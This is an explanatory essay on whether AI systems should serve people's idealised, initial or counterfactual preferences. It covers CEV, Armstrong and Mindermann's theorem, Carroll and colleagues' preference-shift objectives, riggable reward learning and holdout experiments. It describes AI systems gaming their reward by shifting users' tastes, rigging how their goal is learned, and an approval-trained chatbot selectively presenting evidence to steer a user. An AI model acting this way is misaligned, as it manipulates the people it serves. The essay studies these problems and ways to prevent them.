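If Mara rates clips highly because she thinks the app's articles are dull, we could ask how she would rate the clips if she were better informed. Idealised preferences are what a person would want with full information, clear reasoning or further reflection. These preferences would give the developers a standard that still belongs to Mara but can override what she says today. To use it, the developers would need to find out what her idealised preferences are, and the app must not have shaped those too.

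### What a fully informed Mara would want

In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly pictures the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, while nobody praises, shames or rewards her. Brandt expected some desires to fade, such as those that rest on false beliefs or on generalising from untypical examples. Mara would be generalising in this way if a few dull articles had put her off all articles.

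Peter Railton gave a different account in 1986. In his example, Lonnie feels ill while travelling and craves milk, without realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines a fully informed version of Lonnie, called Lonnie-Plus, and asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if Lonnie-Plus were about to take his place. He would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. What Lonnie-Plus wants for himself doesn't matter, because he knows far more than Lonnie and may have different needs.

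The same distinction matters for Mara. A fully informed Mara would already know what every article contained, so she might not want to read any of them. But she could still want the actual Mara, who knows none of this and has a free evening, to read a few.

David Lewis argued in 1989 that to value something is to desire to desire it. Something is a value for us if we would value it after imagining it as fully as possible. He gives the example of a thoughtful addict who desires his euphoria but doesn't value it. Mara's ratings show at most that she desires clips. If she fully imagined a year of clips and a year of articles, and then wished she wanted the articles more, Lewis would use that wish to judge what is a value for her.

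All three accounts could discount Mara's rating of clips if it came from a false belief about articles. Lewis's account could also discount it if she wished she didn't want clips. But none of them would discount it merely because the app had caused it. If her values have changed so that she would still choose speed and variety after learning everything relevant, her preference for clips passes their tests.

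### Can one person judge every life?

It seems that someone can compare two lives fairly only if she knows what each is like from the inside. David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could know this about all the lives a person might lead. If she lived them one after another, her memories of the earlier ones would colour the later ones. If she remembered several ways of life, for example, she couldn't find out what it is like to be an Amish person who knows nothing of the others. She could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But Sobel saw no reason to trust the judgement of someone who had just received the memories of many different people all at once.

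Connie Rosati added that understanding some lives takes traits that one person can't have at the same time. For instance, a trusting person and a suspicious one would experience the same marriage differently. David Velleman had raised a related problem for Brandt. We can present the same fact vividly in words, pictures or numbers, and each may affect a person's desires differently, so "full and vivid information" doesn't determine a single set of desires.

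Philosophers have similarly debated whether anyone can know what a life-changing experience is like before having it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several arguments that people can know quite a lot. Harman points out that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Amy Kind thinks that a person with a good enough imagination could use their experience of babysitting to imagine parenthood. These arguments are least convincing for extreme changes, such as gaining or losing a sense.

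Mara's choice is much easier, because she has read good articles before and would learn most of what she needs to know by reading more of them for two weeks. The objection is therefore a bigger problem for a theory of what makes a whole life go well than for a developer who wants to know which feed would suit her.

Rosati also asked why Mara should care what her informed self thinks, since that self might have become a stranger to her. Sobel imagined that an informed self might see our ordinary lives as we would see life with severe brain damage, and conclude that we would be better off dead. Railton's version helps a little, since Lonnie-Plus has to consider what it would be like to be Lonnie, but the two may still care about different things.

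Rosati later suggested that the informed self's reactions should count only if the actual person, thinking calmly under ordinary conditions, would care about them. This would keep the standard recognisably Mara's own. But after a year with the app, the views she would use to decide which informed self to trust may have changed too.

### Why idealise at all?

In his 2005 article *Why Idealize?*, David Enoch questioned the reason for consulting an idealised self. We ask someone with a reliable watch for the time because the time doesn't depend on what anyone believes. We could consult an informed adviser for the same reason if what is good for Mara didn't depend on her desires. But the theories Enoch had in mind hold that informed desires make things good for a person, so it is unclear why Mara's actual desires couldn't do this just as well. Enoch suspected that philosophers require the desires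 to be informed mainly to avoid embarrassing results, such as that milk is good for Lonnie.

Sobel replied that a desire is about its object, and that someone who misunderstands the object hasn't yet formed an attitude to it as it really is. Lonnie wants something soothing and wrongly thinks milk would be. On this view, he has to be informed about the milk he would actually drink before we can find out what he thinks of it.

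Sobel's reply justifies correcting Mara's beliefs about articles, but it gives less reason to imagine her as calmer, cleverer or more patient than she is. Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealisation overlook how different its roles can be in theories that base a person's good on her attitudes.

Developers can partly avoid Enoch's challenge by treating Mara's informed preferences as evidence of what is good for her, rather than as what makes it good. They would then have reason to prefer her informed judgement because it is more likely to be accurate, just as someone who wants to know the time has reason to prefer a working clock. But they would also have to accept that there is a fact about what is good for her that her judgement could get wrong.

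### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) sets out the best-known plan for giving an AI system idealised preferences as its goal. It starts with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is for box B, although his decision is for box A.

Coherent Extrapolated Volition, or CEV, applies this idea to the whole of humanity. A very powerful AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed. The phrase about the people we wished we were resembles Lewis's account. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but hopes to become someone who hates nobody, Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

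Yudkowsky offers three rough measures of how far to trust such an extrapolation. The examples with Mara are invented.

| Measure | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the result is | Mara might end up preferring either clips or articles, depending on chance events |
| Muddle | How far the person contradicts herself | She would complain about whichever feed she got |
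| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the result to her now | She would need years of education to see why she would want it |

Yudkowsky proposed that the system should be slow to act on a "yes" from our distant future selves and quick to listen to a "no". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our far wiser selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

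By the time he published the essay, he no longer wanted to build these rules into the starting procedure, because they might make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. CEV was meant to find out what procedure humanity would want, which might be quite different from CEV.

Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions might lead to different results, each best by its own standard. He is content with this as long as humanity ends up in "a Nice Place to Live". But if their standards differ on what is nice, we would need a further standard to tell whether we had reached such a place.

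In the model that Carroll and colleagues use for changing preferences, CEV is an example of a privileged reward objective. The developers choose one cognitive state, θ*, and use its reward function to score every step, whatever state the person is in at the time:

$$U_{\text{priv}} = R_{\theta^*}(a_0) + R_{\theta^*}(a_1) + \dots + R_{\theta^*}(a_{H-1})$$

If the developers choose natural Bob as θ*, a system can no longer gain by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. In Diana's case they could choose her energised state, so the trainer would keep nudging her to exercise. Since the two cases have the same numbers, the developers have to choose θ* using their own judgement.

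Even with a fixed standard, a system may have to change the person to score well. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy, but he would hate being one. A system that used his ambitious self's preferences as the standard θ* would make him a poet and keep him one, although he would then rate his life −10 at every step. More information might not help, since he may know that he would be miserable and still want to write poetry.

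### Who chooses the procedure?

Yudkowsky's Fred wanted a diamond all along, so it is easy to see what he got wrong. Most human values are less orderly than that. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of her would value. He had been inclined to accept this view but came to doubt that it picks out a single set of values. Different ways of sorting out a person's disordered wants, habits and principles could leave her with different values.

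Carlsmith imagines "Galaxy Joe", a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with tiny mirrors that bounce light around in complex patterns, for reasons the present Joe can't understand. The present Joe would rather create happy puppies, which Galaxy Joe tells him would be a terrible mistake. Joe can't tell from his counterpart's intelligence or sincerity whether Galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or turned into something whose opinions no longer matter to Joe.

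We might choose the procedure for reflection by giving the person all the facts and leaving out her opinions about how to reflect, but she can't work out from facts alone how to weigh honesty against kindness, or depth against variety. We might instead use the procedure she now favours, but she may be unsure which one that is, or favour one that protects her present beliefs from challenge. Using the procedure her idealised self would favour is circular, because we would first need to know how to idealise her. Carlsmith compares this to defining the best voting system as the one that the best voting system would elect.

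It doesn't help much if the idealised self approves of the procedure that produced her. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could sincerely describe the brainwashing as enlightenment. Similarly, after her year with the app, Mara might say that everyone should watch clips for a year before judging them.

Carlsmith concludes that we can't leave the choice of our values to a hypothetical self. Idealised selves can advise us, but we have to decide how much to listen to them. If he is right, part of what Mara would value on reflection depends on decisions she hasn't yet made. Developers who chose a way of reflecting on her behalf would be making some of those decisions for her.

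### Reflection after a year with the app

Suppose the developers set these doubts aside and try to work out what Mara would want on reflection. She has to start from the values she has now. Let v be her starting values and F(v) the values she would have after reflecting with full information. The app's influence disappears from the result only if she would have ended up in the same place after a year of articles:

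$$F(v_{\text{clips}}) = F(v_{\text{articles}})$$

This would hold if the app had changed only Mara's beliefs, because full information would correct them. It might also hold if people from different backgrounds tend to reach the same conclusions when they think about what matters in life. But if reflection mostly makes a person's existing values more consistent, a Mara who cares about speed will come to value it more consistently. Bruckner's test of endorsement on reflection has the same limitation.

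The result may also depend on the order in which Mara encounters the arguments. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist knows that it would change him too, and that he would afterwards be glad he had read it. If he reads it early, he may approach everything else as an egoist, but it may not move him if he has first spent years caring for other people. Mara's conclusions could likewise depend on whether she starts with an essay about lost concentration or a month of excellent science clips.

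People's judgements of their own values vary in this way over short periods. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites research in which changing the order of survey questions affected the answers. Such effects might disappear with enough thought, or an early conclusion might influence every later one. We can't check which would happen, because nobody has observed a person reflecting with full information.

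Someone also has to supply the information. Nobody could read everything relevant to how they should live, so Mara might well ask a chatbot to select and explain it. If its developers had trained it on her approval, the training would have rewarded it for leading her towards conclusions that made her rate it highly. It could do this without lying, by mentioning every study that found benefits in short videos and leaving out half of the others. The story questions in the experiment by Wen and colleagues showed how convincing a trained model can be when the person can't check its answers.

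Brandt tried to exclude this sort of pressure by allowing only facts into cognitive psychotherapy, with no appeals to prestige or loaded language. But as Velleman's objection implies, whoever presents the facts still has to choose how. Carlsmith considers a different check, whether the same method could have persuaded the person of anything. If the chatbot could have convinced Mara just as easily that she should give up clips, we learn little from her agreement. The check isn't decisive, since people also become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and few would call that brainwashing.

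Mara could get her information from several sources that don't share the chatbot's incentives, including people who disagree with one another. She could also decide in advance that some of her values are not open to argument. She would then be harder to manipulate, but if she decided this after the year with the app, she might protect values the app had given her.

### Telling preferences from mistakes

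Even if Mara would reflect well, the developers can't watch her do it. They have to infer from her present behaviour what she would choose if she made no mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it's impossible to work out from behaviour alone which of a person's choices are mistakes, and that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem.

They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into behaviour. The planner includes all of her skill, habits and biases. The developers see only the resulting policy π, which is what she does in each situation:

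$$p(R) = \pi$$

Suppose Mara always picks an article in the morning and a clip at night. At least four explanations fit.

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Articles in the morning, clips at night | She picks what she wants |
| Contrary | Clips in the morning, articles at night | She picks the opposite of what she wants |
| Indifferent | Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed routine |
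| Tired | Articles at any time | She picks what she wants when rested and the easier option when tired |

An app designed to help her would offer clips at night if the first explanation is right, and articles if the second or fourth is. If the third is right, it wouldn't matter which it offered. More observation can't show which explanation is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the developers already know what she would do in every situation. Any reward function is compatible with her behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner.

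When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. The programs for the first three explanations need little more than a record of what Mara does. The program for the rational one gives 1 point to whatever she picks and 0 to everything else. Since any explanation has to reproduce her behaviour, no program can be much shorter than these.

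The fourth explanation is hardly longer in this example, because Mara makes only two kinds of choice. A real person has many biases, and a full explanation would have to include the size of each. In one study, how much people would pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect any sensible explanation of a human being to be more complex than the three silly ones, though they argue for this rather than prove it.

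They do prove that every explanation has an opposite that is about as simple. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. If we reverse both the planner and the reward function, the two changes cancel out:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

The opposite of the tired Mara wants clips at any time. She picks the option she doesn't want when rested and the easier one when tired, so she too reads articles in the morning and watches clips at night. A program that describes one of them needs only two extra minus signs to describe the other. (The proofs assume a programming language in which such operations are short. Someone could invent a language that made any chosen explanation the shortest.)

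Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we all reject the contrary Mara because of assumptions we bring to the evidence. They call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One of them is Boltzmann rationality, which allows only for random mistakes. If Mara regularly chose clips because she was tired, this assumption would imply that she liked them.

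The tests that could separate Mara's values from her reports need such assumptions too. Suppose she returned to her old ratings when asked at a better time. To conclude that tiredness had distorted the later ones, we would have to assume that people judge better when rested. Asking her about it would only give us more behaviour to interpret. But most people would accept this assumption, and Mara probably would too. The theorem shows that developers need to assume something, but some assumptions are much easier to defend than others.

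Agreement isn't always easy to find. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which gamble was the rational choice, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

The same problem affects attempts to detect manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system manipulates someone when it pushes her into situations where her choices serve her own reward function badly. An app that showed Mara most of its clips late at night would be manipulating her if the explanation based on tiredness were true, but serving her well if the rational explanation were true.

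### More cautious uses of idealised preferences

Developers might not need a complete account of what Mara would want if they could find conclusions that people reach from many different starting points. They could recruit heavy users, people who had just installed the app and people who had never used it, give them all the same good articles and clips, and let them discuss the results. Carlsmith thinks that his possible idealised selves would agree on some things even if they disagreed on much else. For example, he thinks no plausible idealised self would want to spend his resources on eating bricks or torturing cats.

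Agreement after reflection would be good evidence if people reached it independently. It would be weaker evidence if they had all spent years with similar apps, since the apps could have shifted their preferences in the same direction. People might also agree only on the easy questions. For example, they could all reject a feed of scams but split evenly on whether they prefer clips or articles.

Another approach is to correct only errors that the developers can name. They could correct Mara's false belief that the app's articles are dull, ask for ratings earlier in the evening, and tell her which items the app had hidden. Researchers have built models of this kind, which infer a person's preferences together with specific biases such as short-sighted planning. Each correction relies on a normative assumption, but the developers can state it and Mara can object to it. This seems the most workable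 use of idealisation for a reading app. It would not address a real change in her values unless the developers called the new values an error, and they would then need a reason other than preferring the old ones.

Idealised preferences could also serve as a veto, in the spirit of Yudkowsky's cheesecake example. The app would not make a change if there was good reason to think that an informed Mara would regret it. This requires less precision than planning her feed, since the developers don't have to know which feed would be best for her. But the veto would protect whatever feed she already has. If the app had replaced her articles before anyone introduced the veto, it could delay their return.

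Yudkowsky also discusses a veto in the other direction, in which a "Last Judge" previews the future that the extrapolation would produce and can reject it. He worries that this would give the past too much power over the future. Many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriage between black and white people. A judge from the present might catch a disastrous error in the extrapolation, but might also block a moral improvement that seemed just as shocking.

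### Reflection in Claude's constitution

The AI company Anthropic now uses a limited form of this idea. It trains its Claude models partly on a description of the character and behaviour it wants them to have. The January 2026 version, *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues 2026), tells Claude not to encourage people to rely on it too much when this isn't in their interest. The document treats reliance as acceptable if the person "would endorse on reflection" relying on Claude in this way. Someone who asks for code, for instance, may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve her own skills.

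This relies much less on reflection than CEV does. Claude has to judge whether a particular user would approve of a particular kind of help, which in Yudkowsky's terms is usually a short-distance extrapolation. Askell and colleagues also warn Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tell it to ask when a request is ambiguous. A user who disagrees with Claude's guess can therefore correct it.

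The difficulty returns when Claude has influenced the person whose approval it is trying to predict. Someone who has turned to Claude for emotional support every day for a year might sincerely endorse the habit, partly because she has stopped confiding in anyone else. Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider more than her endorsement. They want it to care about her having other sources of support, and to draw on what people have long recognised as harmful in a relationship, including flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation. Claude can apply those standards even if she is content.

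What she said earlier can help too. Suppose she told Claude in January that she wanted to learn to program, and by December she is happy to let it write all her code. She may have found better uses for her time, or she may have lost confidence because she never practised. Claude could remind her of what she said and offer to teach her, and she could still say no.

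## Could what people would have wanted without the system serve as the reference?

When Claude reminds a user that in January she wanted to learn programming, it uses her earlier preference as a check on her present one. Developers could go further and judge a system only by preferences it had no part in forming. These could be the preferences users had before they first used the system, or their counterfactual preferences, meaning what they would want now if they had never used it. Making users easier to please would then not improve the system's rating, because the preferences it had changed would not count.

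This standard requires less imagination than ideal reflection does, because we only have to picture Mara as she would have been if she had not installed the app, rather than Mara with perfect information.

### Four objectives

Carroll and colleagues express several standards of this kind in the DR-MDP, their model of a person whose reward function can change. In the formulas below, R_θ(t) is the score a person in cognitive state θ gives to what happens at step t, sums over t cover every step, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing.

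The initial reward objective scores every step by the preferences the person had at the start:

$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t} R_{\theta_0}(t)$$

Mara's tastes at sign-up would therefore judge everything the app ever showed her.

The natural-shift objective allows for the fact that people change anyway. It scores each step by the preferences she would have had by then if the system had done nothing:

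$$U_{\text{natural}} = \sum_{t} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_{\theta}(t)$$

The formula averages over the ways she might have changed. If there was a 70% chance that she would still have preferred articles in June, the scores of someone who prefers articles get a 70% weight in June's total.

The constrained objective lets the person judge each moment as she lives it, as real-time reward does, but only allows policies that leave her preferences on their natural course:

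$$\max_{\pi} \ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} R_{\theta_t}(t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\theta_0, \theta_1, \ldots \mid \pi) = P(\theta_0, \theta_1, \ldots \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

The app could then look for items that Mara would enjoy, as long as they didn't alter what she came to enjoy.

ParetoUD permits some influence. The letters UD stand for "unambiguous desirability", which a policy has if every reachable reward function rates it at least as highly as inaction:

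$$V_{\theta}(\pi) \ \ge \ V_{\theta}(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

As before, V_θ(π) is the expected total score of policy π when R_θ scores every step. A reward function is reachable if some policy could lead the person to have it. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that it couldn't improve under one reachable reward function without making it worse under another.

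### Derek becomes a poet

Parfit's would-be poet, whom Carroll and colleagues call Derek, shows that a system can serve someone's initial preferences and change them in the process. Derek will not pursue poetry unless his AI assistant motivates him. The score of −10 in the table comes from the paper, and the other scores are invented.

| | Each step of ordinary life | Each step as a poet |
|---|---|---|
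| Ambitious Derek | 0 | +10 |
| Derek once he is a poet | 0 | −10 |

Derek wants to be a poet, but becoming one would end that ambition. Under the initial reward objective, ten steps as a poet earn 100 points and ten steps of ordinary life earn nothing, so the assistant still does best by making him a poet. It therefore has a reason to change his preferences even though it has no stake in what he wants later.

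The natural-shift objective gives the same result, because Derek would have kept dreaming of poetry if the assistant had left him alone. The constrained objective rules poetry out because becoming a poet would change him. ParetoUD also rules it out, since the later Derek would score ten steps as a poet at −100 and ten steps of ordinary life at 0. Carroll and colleagues judge it better to leave him alone, though a friend who knew how much poetry meant to him might disagree.

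The initial and natural-shift objectives also do badly with clickbait. In the earlier example, a trusting reader gave 10 points for clickbait and 6 for news, and a single piece of clickbait disillusioned her. If her trusting self judges all ten items, ten pieces of clickbait get 100 points and ten news stories get 60. But by the scores she would give at the time, the clickbait would total 19, because she would give the first piece 10 points and, once disillusioned, the other nine 1 point each.

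### Lock-in

A system with no incentive to change a person's preferences may still have an incentive to keep them from changing. Lock-in occurs when a system keeps serving a person's earlier preferences, or restores them, although she might have had good reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues borrow the term from discussions of how advanced AI might fix the values of whole societies in place. In their example, Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers record his initial preferences. If he later lost interest in conspiracy theories by chance, a system with the initial reward objective would do best by drawing him back in.

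They also describe a cooking game in which a person and a robot work as a team. Apart from the team's score, the player at first cares only about serving finished dishes, but she comes to enjoy whatever task she does. After putting one onion in a pot, she would like handling onions as much as serving dishes. A robot that maximised her initial reward would do best by blocking her way to the onions, even when using one would have raised the score.

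Judging the robot by the player's natural preferences would help only if she would have discovered onions without it. This is a serious limitation for systems that people use to change themselves. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. With the initial reward objective, the chatbot would encourage those patterns. With the natural-shift objective, it would stop encouraging them only once Charlie would have questioned them without its help, which might never happen. Under the constrained objective, it would not be allowed to change his mind any sooner, although he may have started using it for that purpose.

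### Why ParetoUD may permit only inaction

ParetoUD would allow the chatbot to change Charlie if all his possible selves preferred the result to inaction. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would favour whichever career they chose, but every possible Taylor thinks staying stuck is the worst outcome. ParetoUD would therefore let an assistant encourage either career. We don't need to put the selves' scores on a common scale, the problem that troubled Pettigrew, because each self compares the policy with inaction only by its own standards.

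But one objection is enough to block a policy. Natural Bob blocks every conspiracy theory, and tired Diana blocks every nudge to exercise, so in both cases the system is only allowed to do nothing. The more ways a system can change people, the more selves can object. Some of those selves would exist only if the system created them, yet their objections count as much as anyone's. If no action passes the test, Carroll and colleagues suggest that the developers should reconsider whether to build the system.

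Agreement among a person's selves doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. In another of their examples, a man always drinks one unit of water less than he aims for. He aims for two units a day and drinks one. An assistant could make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. All his possible selves would rather he drank two than one, so ParetoUD allows the assistant to do this, even though he would then rate his days at −5 instead of −1. Each self compares the two amounts of water at its own fixed level of worry, so none of them takes the added worry into account.

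### Learning a goal without choosing it

These objectives treat people's reward functions as known, but in practice a system has to learn them, often from the same people it is influencing. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn a reward function while pursuing it. In the paper's example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as her goal. Banking is the easier goal and would earn her 10 points, while medicine would earn her 1.

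| What the child believes beforehand | Can she tilt the odds by choosing whom to ask? | Can her choice decide the answer? | Her learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her parents will agree, on either career | No | No | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, whatever the other says | No | Yes, when they disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Her mother will say banker and her father doctor | Yes | Yes | Riggable |

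A learning process is riggable if the learner can push the expected result towards one reward function. Otherwise it is unriggable, which means that the expected reward function is the same whatever policy π the learner follows:

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid h] \quad \text{is the same for every } \pi$$

Here h is the history of everything the learner did and observed. The learning process is uninfluenceable if the world μ alone determines the right reward function, and the history is only evidence about which world the learner is in:

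$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. The reverse doesn't always hold, but Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the set of possible worlds is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart. The counterpart gives the same expected reward function after any history, so it leads to the same best behaviour.

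A learner can still exploit an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white and earns a point if white wins, or plays black and earns a point if black wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the two reward rules without swapping the colours. Each rule still has a 50% chance of being chosen, but the program now earns its point by losing, which is much easier.

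With a riggable process, a learner may do worse by every goal it could end up with. Suppose the child knows that her mother will say banker and her father doctor, and that asking her mother loses her a point whichever career is right. By either standard, she would do better to ask her father. But then she would score herself as a doctor and get 1 point, while asking her mother lets her score herself as a banker and get 9.

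To prevent this, Armstrong and colleagues offer a construction that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. They compare it to instructions about an envelope. If we tell a system to maximise the reward that someone will have written in the envelope an hour from now, it can write the reward itself. If we tell it to maximise the reward that someone would have written if we had never switched the system on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. In general, we choose a default policy π₀ and work out what the learner would have concluded by following it in each possible world:

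$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h)$$

They tested this in a small grid where a simulated child could walk to either parent, to some money or to a stethoscope. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor". The ordinary learner avoided both parents because half of the banker's reward counted until it asked. It took the money and scored 4.9 points by its own calculation, but −0.1 by the correct reward function. The counterfactual learner went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

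In these tests, the correct reward function is whatever the mother would say, because the default policy is to ask her. If the default had been to ask the father, his answer would have been correct. The construction would similarly prevent Mara's app from gaining by changing her ratings, but it gives no reason to think the ratings she would have given without the app are the right ones. A bad default would also be hard to correct later. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so developers have to settle a great deal in advance.

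### Leaving one route out of the reward

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, apply a counterfactual to one part of the world instead of the whole learning process. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. People's preferences are their main example. When the app shows Mara a good item, she may use the app more because it serves her well, or because the item has changed what she likes. A path-specific objective counts only the first effect. It calculates the total reward U for an action a as though the delicate part, Z, had developed as it would have under a default action ā:

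$$U_{\text{path}}(a) = U(a, Z_{\bar{a}})$$

In their illustration, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. A short cut would earn 10, but a person is standing in it, and the robot could push him into the river. With the path-specific objective, the robot calculates the value of the short cut as if he were still standing there, so it takes the long way. But if he fell in by accident, the robot would use the short cut. An app trained this way would have no incentive to shift Mara's taste towards clips, but if her taste changed as a side effect, the app would recommend videos to match her new taste.

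Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the default course. Developers can simulate a policy they trust, use a rule for how preferences usually develop, or hold preferences fixed. The researchers tried all three in a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. Each method slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. An accurate recommender keeps showing people the topics they already like, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

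Removing the incentive therefore protects people only if their preferences are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since influences from many directions shape them. A taste for clips that grows with every clip watched is probably less stable. Developers would also have to rely on a simulation of their users, because experiments can't identify these path-specific effects beyond a single step without further assumptions.

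### Penalising a recommender for changing its users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to build such a simulation from data that companies already have. They trained a model on records of what earlier recommenders had shown people and what those people chose. At each step, the model estimates a user's preferences and predicts what she will pick, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they had it make recommendations to the model, added the model's predicted choices to the history, and repeated the process. Other researchers model how people change using existing theories from psychology or from studies of how opinions spread, as *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes.

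They then trained recommenders on a sum of three scores:

$$\text{score} = r(u_{\text{now}}) + \nu_1\, r(u_{\text{initial}}) + \nu_2\, r(u_{\text{natural}})$$

Each r is the value of the items a user chose, judged by her present preferences, her initial preferences, or the preferences she would have had with a recommender that picked items at random. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ determine how much the last two count. A clip that Mara now loves would score lower if she would not have enjoyed it at sign-up or after a year of random items.

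The tests used simulated users because nobody can directly observe real people's preferences to check the estimates. These users adapted to their options in something like Elster's sense, moving towards preferences they expected the feed to satisfy. The researchers also made users with certain preferences choose more predictably, which gave a recommender an incentive to steer users towards those preferences. The table shows the average score per user.

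| Recommender | By present preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next item | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans over many steps | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans over many steps, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead was the most engaging, but only when judged by the standards of users it had changed. Training on all three scores reduced engagement by about 30% and kept users much closer to what they would otherwise have been.

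Those figures come from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. When the researchers trained them on the learned model instead, as a company would have to, the three scores together came to 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. But the learned model overestimated the natural-preference score of the harmful recommender in the table, putting it at 2.05 when the true figure was −1.09. It still ranked the recommenders correctly, so developers could have used it to choose between them, but not to decide whether one was safe enough to release.

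Real people would be harder to predict, since their preferences also depend on beliefs about the world outside the feed. The researchers also designed their simulation so that the system would benefit from changing people, which may not be true of every product.

### Holdouts and their neighbours

Developers can estimate what real people would have wanted without the system by keeping some of them away from it. In a randomised holdout, a company leaves a randomly chosen group out of a change and compares them with everyone else. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) describes one that Twitter began in June 2016. Twitter randomly assigned 1% of accounts to go without algorithmic recommendations and another 4% to a comparison group, and each account kept its assignment for life.

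Long holdouts matter here because tastes may take months to change. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes that platforms run them continuously, exempting some users from design changes for at least 12 months, publish the overall results, and submit to independent audits. *Experiments are the Best Kind of Transparency* (Thorburn, Stray and Bengani, 2024) notes that only platform employees and their occasional academic partners can run such experiments, so at present outsiders mostly have to trust what the platforms report.

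Mara's developers could put a random tenth of new users on a waiting list, then ask everyone to rate the same items a year later. The difference between the two groups' average ratings would be an estimate of the app's average effect, provided the app didn't affect the people still waiting.

That condition fails if the two groups live together. Suppose people in Mara's town would rate clips at 5 if the app didn't exist, but rate them at 8 after using it for a year. People on the waiting list rate clips at 7, because their friends send them clips and the local magazine has replaced its essays with videos to compete. The holdout would show an effect of 1 point when the real effect on users was 3. A holdout would detect less of the app's influence the more the app changed the whole town. If the people on the waiting list had instead grown sick of everyone else's clips and rated them at 4, the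 holdout would have exaggerated the effect.

One group can also affect the other through the data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes an experiment on a large recommender in which the control group began to consume more recently published content, although its own algorithm had not changed. Both groups' algorithms were learning from the same data. Brennan, Lin and Peng (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this "symbiosis bias" and found it in a large test on a global recommender. In simulations, they reduced it by assigning whole clusters of users together, by training each algorithm only on its own users' data, or by dividing up the content as well as the users. Each design caused new problems. For instance, separating the data leaves each algorithm with less to learn from.

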